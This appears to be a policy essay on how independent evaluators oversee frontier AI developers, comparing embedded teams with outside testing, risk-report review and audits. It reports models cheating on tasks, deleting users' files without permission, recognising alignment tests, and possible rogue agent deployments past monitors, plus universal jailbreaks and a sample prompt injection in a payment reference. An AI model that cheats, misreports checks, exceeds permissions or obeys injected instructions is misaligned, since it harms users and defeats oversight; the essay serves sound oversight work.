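Some of the package would be easy to copy. A second organisation could repeat a fifth of the attacks on a developer's monitor and compare the results, though this would mean more testing and another group of outsiders in the building. It would be much harder to repeat a judgement such as METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, because there is no measurement to check it against. Random assignment also makes little sense when only two or three organisations can do the job, though somebody other than the developer could choose among them.

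A central fund is feasible, but its independence depends on who runs it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding. This would stop a single developer from cutting off an evaluator it disliked. But if developers' representatives awarded the grants, an evaluator would have to worry about annoying the whole industry. A fixed levy, with grants decided by people the developers can't dismiss, would be closer to what worked in Gujarat.

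### Bank examiners

Anthropic cites resident bank examiners as a model, but some of their failures are well documented. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report, based on interviews with about two dozen people, described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One person told him that regulatory capture had set in within three weeks.

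Carmen Segarra's case is more disputed. She joined the New York Fed in 2011 as an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs, and concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and the New York Fed dismissed her after about seven months. She said it was for refusing to change her finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a court threw out her lawsuit. But her secret recordings of meetings made public how reluctant some colleagues were to press the bank.

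Embedded examiners may hear about problems that a distant reviewer would miss, but they don't always follow them up. Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In a 2017 review of its own supervision of the bank, the OCC found that its examiners knew by early 2010 of some 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming sales incentives. It found no sign that they had investigated the cause properly.

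Rotation can cause failures too. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades made by its Chief Investment Office. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that New York Fed staff had recommended examining that office years earlier, but nobody had done it. The supervisors had also lost much of their knowledge of the office through staff turnover during a 2011 reorganisation. Rotation therefore needs a written list of unfinished work, with a named person responsible for each item.

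### Nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits each resident inspector's posting at a power plant to seven years, partly to keep inspectors objective. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole nearly through the lid of the reactor vessel. A 2004 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that inspectors had seen signs of the leak but hadn't understood how serious it was.

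The clearest evidence of deference came from the Commission's headquarters. Months before the discovery, officials there had considered ordering an early shutdown to check for cracks, but they let the plant run until February. The Commission's inspector general concluded that they did so largely to reduce the cost to the plant's owner. Moving inspectors out of the plant wouldn't have prevented that decision.

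The Japanese parliamentary commission on the 2011 Fukushima disaster concluded that the plant's operator, TEPCO, had captured its regulators, who knew far less about the technology than the company did. Regulators who don't understand a plant have to rely on what its owner tells them, even if they work far away from it.

### How far these cases apply to AI

Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have legal powers. A bank can't refuse to admit an examiner who wrote a harsh report last year, and a regulator can order the bank to fix the problems reported. An AI developer can choose another evaluator when the agreement ends, so AI evaluators are more exposed to pressure over access than bank and nuclear inspectors, whose failures are the best documented. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that concern about discouraging future invitations had influenced their Hugging Face report. Legal powers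 alone wouldn't protect AI evaluators from capture, because it happened in banking and nuclear power even though inspectors had those powers.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and companies. A law could partly correct this. Andrew Freedman of the policy nonprofit Fathom favours government licensing of evaluators. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". In September, California's governor signed one bill to set up a framework for independent verification organisations and another to create a register of AI auditors. Licensing lets a state remove a careless evaluator, but developers can still pick the most lenient licensed evaluator.

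Reactors change little over a seven-year posting, whereas an AI developer may rebuild its monitoring in a few months, so an AI evaluator's detailed knowledge goes out of date sooner. The friendships she forms at the developer last just as long, however. Postings should therefore be much shorter than seven years. Rapid change also makes each handover riskier, because the newcomer has to learn a system that is still changing.

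Finally, banks have far more people watching them. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected that large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. Six METR employees at Anthropic have none of that experience to draw on. A small team short of time will also tend to rely on helpful employees to tell it where to look, and can easily adopt the host's view as a result.

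### The case for staying close

Strict separation can make oversight less effective. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, found that after American bank regulators closed local field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail than similar banks. The offices were near the banks, not inside them, so the study doesn't directly test resident examiners. But it suggests that, for those banks, the benefits of local knowledge outweighed any harm from capture.

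There are also very few people to choose from. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and many people who can test a frontier model learned how at a developer. Charnock and colleagues argue that excluding everyone with past connections to a developer would be impractical and undesirable. Their argument is persuasive for past employment, since a former OpenAI engineer may know where OpenAI's monitoring is weak. It is much less persuasive for current shareholdings or job negotiations, since plenty of experts could sell their shares or postpone an interview until the report is out.

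Cooling-off periods are harder to justify in a small field, but they can be short and paid. An evaluation organisation could pay departing staff for six months before they join a developer they assessed. If two people a year made this move, the organisation would pay the equivalent of one extra salary a year. Someone determined to join the developer could still wait six months, but would have less reason to please a particular manager there in the final weeks of an assessment.

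Review by colleagues who aren't embedded may be the most useful way to keep a team independent when it has to work closely with the developer. Charnock and colleagues suggest it for long postings and for cases where there are too few evaluators to rotate. At Anthropic, it conflicts with confidentiality. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the work of METR's embedded team. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also excludes the colleagues best placed to notice that the team has become too forgiving. Anthropic could clear one or two METR reviewers who work off site and have no regular contact with its staff. Each quarter, they would read the evidence behind the team's main conclusions and ask why it had dropped any concerns raised in its earlier notes.

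Gradual rotation could preserve most of the knowledge. If a team of six replaced two people every six months, each would stay for 18 months, and there would always be four experienced members to train the newcomers. If each newcomer needed two months to become useful, the team would lose four of its 36 person-months every half-year, or about 11 per cent of its capacity. The rotation would also require four new people a year for each developer. METR could probably manage that at Anthropic, but would struggle at three developers at once.

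## Dividing the work with external reviewers

There are too few embedded evaluators to use them on questions that outsiders could answer just as well. Outsiders can test a model through an interface before release, review a developer's risk report, or audit whether the developer complied with a standard. METR has tested models remotely, reviewed risk reports and worked inside developers' offices, so its record gives some idea of what extra access adds.

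| | Interface testing | Risk report review | Compliance audit | Embedded work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What assessors see | The model's behaviour on set tasks | The developer's argument and the evidence it cites | Records of whether staff followed the rules | Live systems, staff and unpublished records |
| What they miss | The developer's own agents, permissions and monitors | Facts the developer left out | Whether the rules are good enough | Whatever the agreement excludes, and how other developers compare |
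| Cost | Skilled testers and a lot of computing, but little of the developer's time | A few readers for a few weeks | Much staff time spent finding records | About 3 to 28 person-weeks in METR's finished cases, plus the developer's staff time |
| Speed | Results by release day | Roughly one to three months after the report | Usually once a year | Same-day warnings to the developer; public reports take weeks |
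| Can outsiders check the result? | Largely, by repeating tests on the released model | Partly, by reading the public version of the report | Only if the auditor publishes the criteria and evidence | Very little if the developer redacts the evidence |

The figure of 28 person-weeks is for METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic (2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks). The entries on audits are partly guesses, because the laws that call for them are new.

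### Testing before release

External reviewers can publish the results of interface tests by the time a model is released. METR published its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, according to *Updates*, its dated list of its work. OpenAI began a limited preview that day and released the model to everyone on 9 July, so most customers could read the findings before they could use the model. METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5 appeared on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model.

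The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol also found problems. METR reported that the model cheated more than any other public model it had assessed, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for the model's hacking abilities within hours. A jailbreak gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and a universal one works on many different forbidden requests. OpenAI says it dealt with these jailbreaks before the public release.

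External reviewers are well suited to testing safeguards against misuse because the attackers are outsiders too. A tester who has read a filter's code might find more weaknesses, but one who gets past the filter without seeing the code provides better evidence of what an outside attacker could do.

But interface testers are running short of difficult tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a skilled person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. A model that completed all five could still plausibly have a true success rate as low as 55 per cent on tasks of that length (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Embedded evaluators are short of such tasks too, but they can watch how the model does on research projects that last for days.

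Remote testing also means that sensitive access exists outside the developer's buildings. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public infrastructure. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. Losing a key to an unreleased model with its guardrails removed would have been much worse.

The main advantage of interface testing is that other people can repeat much of it. Once a model is on sale, a sceptical academic can buy access and run similar tasks. She can't repeat tests that relied on the model's raw reasoning or on a version without guardrails, but she can check some of the results herself.

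### Reviewing a developer's risk report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Anthropic's models at the time posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the models themselves that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report as practice for possible future obligations. It also released two reviews of the report, one by two of its own staff and one by METR.

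METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a good example of external review. METR split Anthropic's case into separate claims, including one for each of nine routes to a catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It rated each claim on whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. Separate ratings let a reviewer accept a conclusion while rejecting some of the arguments for it.

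METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of facts its assessment would depend on, and followed up on some of the answers. For example, it asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR mostly had to trust the replies, whereas an embedded evaluator could have tested the monitors herself. METR also couldn't publish the completed checklist.

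METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Claude Opus 4 might reason in a misaligned way by something like instinct, without writing anything down, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. A careful outside reader can notice that sort of gap in an argument, but finding out whether the model behaves that way requires experiments on it.

The review also improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. But this also means the public sees a cleaner argument than the one the company first made. METR later solved this problem well. In March and May 2026, it published separate reviews of Anthropic's original and revised texts and recommended that people read the review of the original.

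The March review covered Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised them as tests and they had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR (2026) lists its own measurements and some preliminary test results among its evidence, so the review combined document review with interface testing.

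METR added that its confidence came partly from the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence for a released model, but an outside reviewer would have nothing similar for a model that only the developer's staff use.

The October review of Anthropic's section on misalignment was the most limited of the five. Anthropic gave Jurkovic and colleagues no evidence beyond its internal report, and it had the right to veto publication or redact any part of their review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about their review, but if Anthropic had vetoed a review, readers would never have heard of it.

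Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the document under review, also includes Claude's assessment of its misalignment section. A model can check a long argument cheaply and may well catch contradictions that tired people miss. But Claude is not an independent reviewer, since the argument is about whether Anthropic's models can be trusted.

### The May and November verdicts

METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating research and development. In May, it concluded that the argument in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the conclusion that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low. Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could become dangerous by greatly speeding up research, well before it could do the research alone.

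METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, covers the August report. METR found that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. It used the private version of the report and the internal data from its November assessment to write the review.

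Better access probably explains part of the difference. In May METR could show that an argument was weak, whereas in November it could compare the argument with internal measurements. But the report and the models had changed too. The August report covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, and Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research in the meantime. METR's task was also different, since in May it was mainly judging whether a document made its case, and in November whether some models had passed a threshold.

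A fairer comparison would give the same risk reports to two teams, one with only the documents and the other working inside the company. Each would write down its verdict before talking to the other. If they agreed on four reports out of five, the developer could save its inside access for other questions. If the team with only the documents kept missing crossed thresholds, that would be a strong case for never relying on documents alone. The comparison would take a few extra weeks of readers' time per report.

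The November review was also slow. METR published it 16 weeks after the date it assessed, and by then Anthropic had released newer models. That is a long wait for an outside opinion on an early-warning threshold. An embedded team that followed the measurements as they came in could have warned the company much sooner.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* falls between interface testing and embedded work. METR examined whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it tested the internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had shared, and it wrote a private report for each company before the public one.

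METR organised the evidence by means (what harmful things agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). It concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the coming months. The evidence included METR's March exercise inside Anthropic, so even this mostly external study relied partly on embedded work.

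METR acknowledged several compromises. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving its information for publication, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR challenged redactions only when they seemed important. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

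With the last of these choices, METR gave up much of the advantage of studying four companies together. A customer choosing a supplier would like to know which company's monitoring is worst, and a team embedded at one developer can't tell her. METR had reasons not to rank the companies, since they might not have taken part again and the data may not have been comparable. It tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026, and even a few anonymous comparisons, such as the range of monitoring coverage across the companies, would be useful.

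### Auditing against a standard

A compliance auditor checks records to see whether people followed a written rule. Suppose a developer's policy requires a risk review before staff use any new model. The auditor lists the 40 models and major updates that staff began using last year and compares the date of each review with the date of first use. She finds that three reviews came late. A second auditor could confirm this finding from the same records, but it doesn't show whether the other 37 reviews were any good.

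An audit is therefore only as demanding as the rule it applies. A developer that promises monitoring "where appropriate" can hardly fail an audit, unlike one that promises to monitor "all agents that can edit training code". Developers that write their own rules and face legal penalties for breaking them have a reason to make the rules vaguer. Publishing the rules helps a little, because critics can point to the vague wording.

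Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something much more ambitious. Their auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims using secure access to unpublished information, and would look at the whole company, including internal use and decision-making. The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit:

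- **AAL-1** represents the best practice of early 2026. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly speak about one system. The paper recommends this as a baseline for frontier AI in general.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to unpublished information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
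- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** require auditors to take still less for granted. At AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper considers neither level feasible yet.

METR's November assessment seems close to AAL-2 on one question, but it didn't cover the company as a whole. Embedding evaluators isn't enough to reach AAL-4, because an embedded evaluator still works with logs that the company's systems produce and could miss a separate computing cluster that nobody mentioned.

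Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. An auditor might certify that monitors cover every agent with access to model weights, on condition that the company doesn't add new agents or replace the monitors. A company that made one of these changes every two months would need the finding rechecked about six times a year. An embedded team seems well suited to the rechecking because it would hear about the changes.

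### What laws and voluntary agreements require

Of the rules discussed here, Illinois's SB 315 has the clearest audit requirement. Its annual third-party audit covers a section of the law that requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. According to Charnock and colleagues, the framework must describe, among other things, how a developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and test its safeguards. Developers have considerable freedom over what their frameworks promise, so a company could probably pass the audit with a weak one.

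California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, and a developer that used none can say so. The state's two September bills on verifiers and auditors seem to deal more with who can do this work than with requiring developers to commission it.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The two main exceptions are for models that are as safe as one already assessed, and for developers that searched early for a qualified evaluator but couldn't find one. The second exception could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce.

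The White House accord also calls for outside auditors, but it is not legally enforceable. None of these rules appears to give evaluators a right to work inside a developer. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR's access still depends on company policies. For now, the law mostly supports remote tests and audits of paperwork.

### Government institutes

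Government testers have some advantages over private evaluators. They don't need a developer's money, they can run the same tests on every company's models, and they may have classified information about what attackers are trying to do. State power can also back them, although the UK's AI Security Institute has no legal right to demand a model. The US government showed in June 2026 how strongly a state can react to an outside finding.

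Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Anthropic's Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the government banned non-US citizens from using the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. No published finding by an embedded evaluator has affected a product as drastically.

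The case also shows the danger of acting on a single test. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, said other public models gave attackers just as much help, and asked for a shared way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. The request was self-interested but reasonable, since outsiders had no agreed scale for confirming or disputing the government's decision. The Center for AI Safety cites a Financial Times report that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would help set and monitor such standards.

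Governments could also read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment. Mother Jones reports that one sceptic of rapid AI progress complained that the published version was "missing too much". Zvi suggested that Congress subpoena the company and read everything. A small technical team at a government institute would probably do this better than a committee of politicians, though it would need legal authority and good security.

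### Who should answer which question

How to divide the work depends mainly on where the evidence is and who needs to believe the result. If the evidence exists only in a company's live systems, someone has to examine it from inside the company. If a customer or regulator has to rely on the result, people outside the company should be able to repeat at least part of the work.

| Question | Who should answer it | Why |
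|---|---|---|
| Can a stranger get past the model's safeguards? | Outsiders | They have the same starting point as an attacker |
| How does one developer's model compare with another's? | Outsiders | They can give every model the same test |
| Does the written safety case make sense? | Outsiders | They haven't got used to the company's assumptions |
| Do monitors cover the most dangerous agents? | Insiders | The answer is in live systems and changes often |
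| Do staff act on the monitors' flags? | Insiders | Written procedures may not match what people do at the weekend |
| Did training reward deception? | Insiders | They need checkpoints, rewards and training tasks |
| Has a model crossed a danger threshold? | Both | Insiders have the measurements, and outsiders can challenge the interpretation |
| What happened in a serious incident? | Both | Insiders have the logs, and the victim has evidence of its own |
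| Did the company follow its rules? | Both | An auditor checks the records, and insiders know which records are incomplete |

"Insiders" here includes a developer's own safety staff, who can do most of this work faster than a visitor can. Embedded evaluators add the most value on questions where the company has a strong interest in a particular answer.

An embedded team with full access could probably do the external reviewers' work too, but this would use up scarce staff on tests that don't need them, and nobody outside could repeat the results. Good documentation might eventually make embedding unnecessary for slow-moving matters such as who approves a release. That seems unlikely for monitoring, where the March exercise found faults that the company didn't know about and so couldn't have documented.

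Where possible, different organisations should test a developer's models, review its risk reports and place a team in its offices. METR now does all three for Anthropic. If METR's embedded team recommends a change to a monitor and METR then reviews the risk report's section on monitoring, it is partly assessing its own work. METR could give the review to staff who had no part in the embedded work, but a review by a separate organisation would be more convincing.

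### A developer with a new model

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to its own staff in March and to sell it from May. Outside assessors can spare the company 200 person-weeks a year. It might divide them like this:

| Work | Person-weeks |
|---|---|
| Two embedded evaluators all year | 90 |
| Interface tests of four models | 32 |
| Reviews of two risk reports | 12 |
| One compliance audit | 20 |
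| Reserve for incidents and urgent questions | 46 |

Most of these figures are rough guesses, but judging by METR's work, the reserve would cover one assessment as large as METR's in November, plus three monitoring exercises like the one at OpenAI.

In February, before staff get the model, the embedded evaluators check what its agents will be able to reach and plant test cases for the monitors. In March and April, outside testers try to get past the safeguards through the interface. The developer first tells them nothing about the filters, to learn what a stranger could do. It then gives them the details for a second round.

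A third organisation reviews the risk report before the release in May. It has no access to the live systems, but it can ask the embedded evaluators to check particular facts. For example, if the report claims that monitors read 99 per cent of agent traffic, the reviewer can ask the evaluators to pick 100 of yesterday's sessions at random and count how many a monitor read. The reviewer chooses the claim, so the company can't limit the check to its best numbers, and the evaluators can report the count without revealing how the monitors work.

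The annual auditor later checks whether each of these steps happened on time. If the embedded evaluators found a serious fault in February, she looks for the repair, the retest and the signature of whoever accepted any remaining risk.

### A bank buying an agent

A bank has less choice because it can't put its own people inside the developer. Suppose it buys an agent that investigates suspicious payments and is built on another company's frontier model. The bank's model validator has to rely on outsiders' reports for facts about the model, and should assess for herself how the bank uses it.

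She starts with the published tests, and checks which version of the model they covered and whether its safeguards were on. If the agent runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, she can use METR's finding about cheating to decide what to look for. For example, the agent might claim to have checked a payment against the sanctions list when it hadn't. She runs it on 200 old cases and compares its claims with the logs. If it claimed a check in six cases where the logs show no lookup (3 per cent), the true rate could plausibly be between about 1 and 6 per cent. That would mean roughly 10 to 60 false claims a week at 1,000 cases a week, so the bank should have its own software run the check instead of the agent.

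Some users also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files without permission. An OpenAI employee replied that this was very rare and came from unsafe configurations, according to the Center for AI Safety. The validator can't determine how rare it is, but she can check whether the bank's agent has permission to delete case files and, if it does, ask for that permission to be removed.

The bank should pay an outside firm to attack the finished system, because people who helped set up the agent are less likely to think of tricks that would fool it. The testers might hide an instruction in a payment reference, such as an order to close the case, and see whether the agent obeys. Several banks that use the same product could share the cost, although each would still have to check its own agent's permissions.

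The bank's internal auditors can check once a year that the validator approved every change before it went live. Each model update requires the vendor or an independent tester to report what changed, and the validator to rerun her 200 cases.
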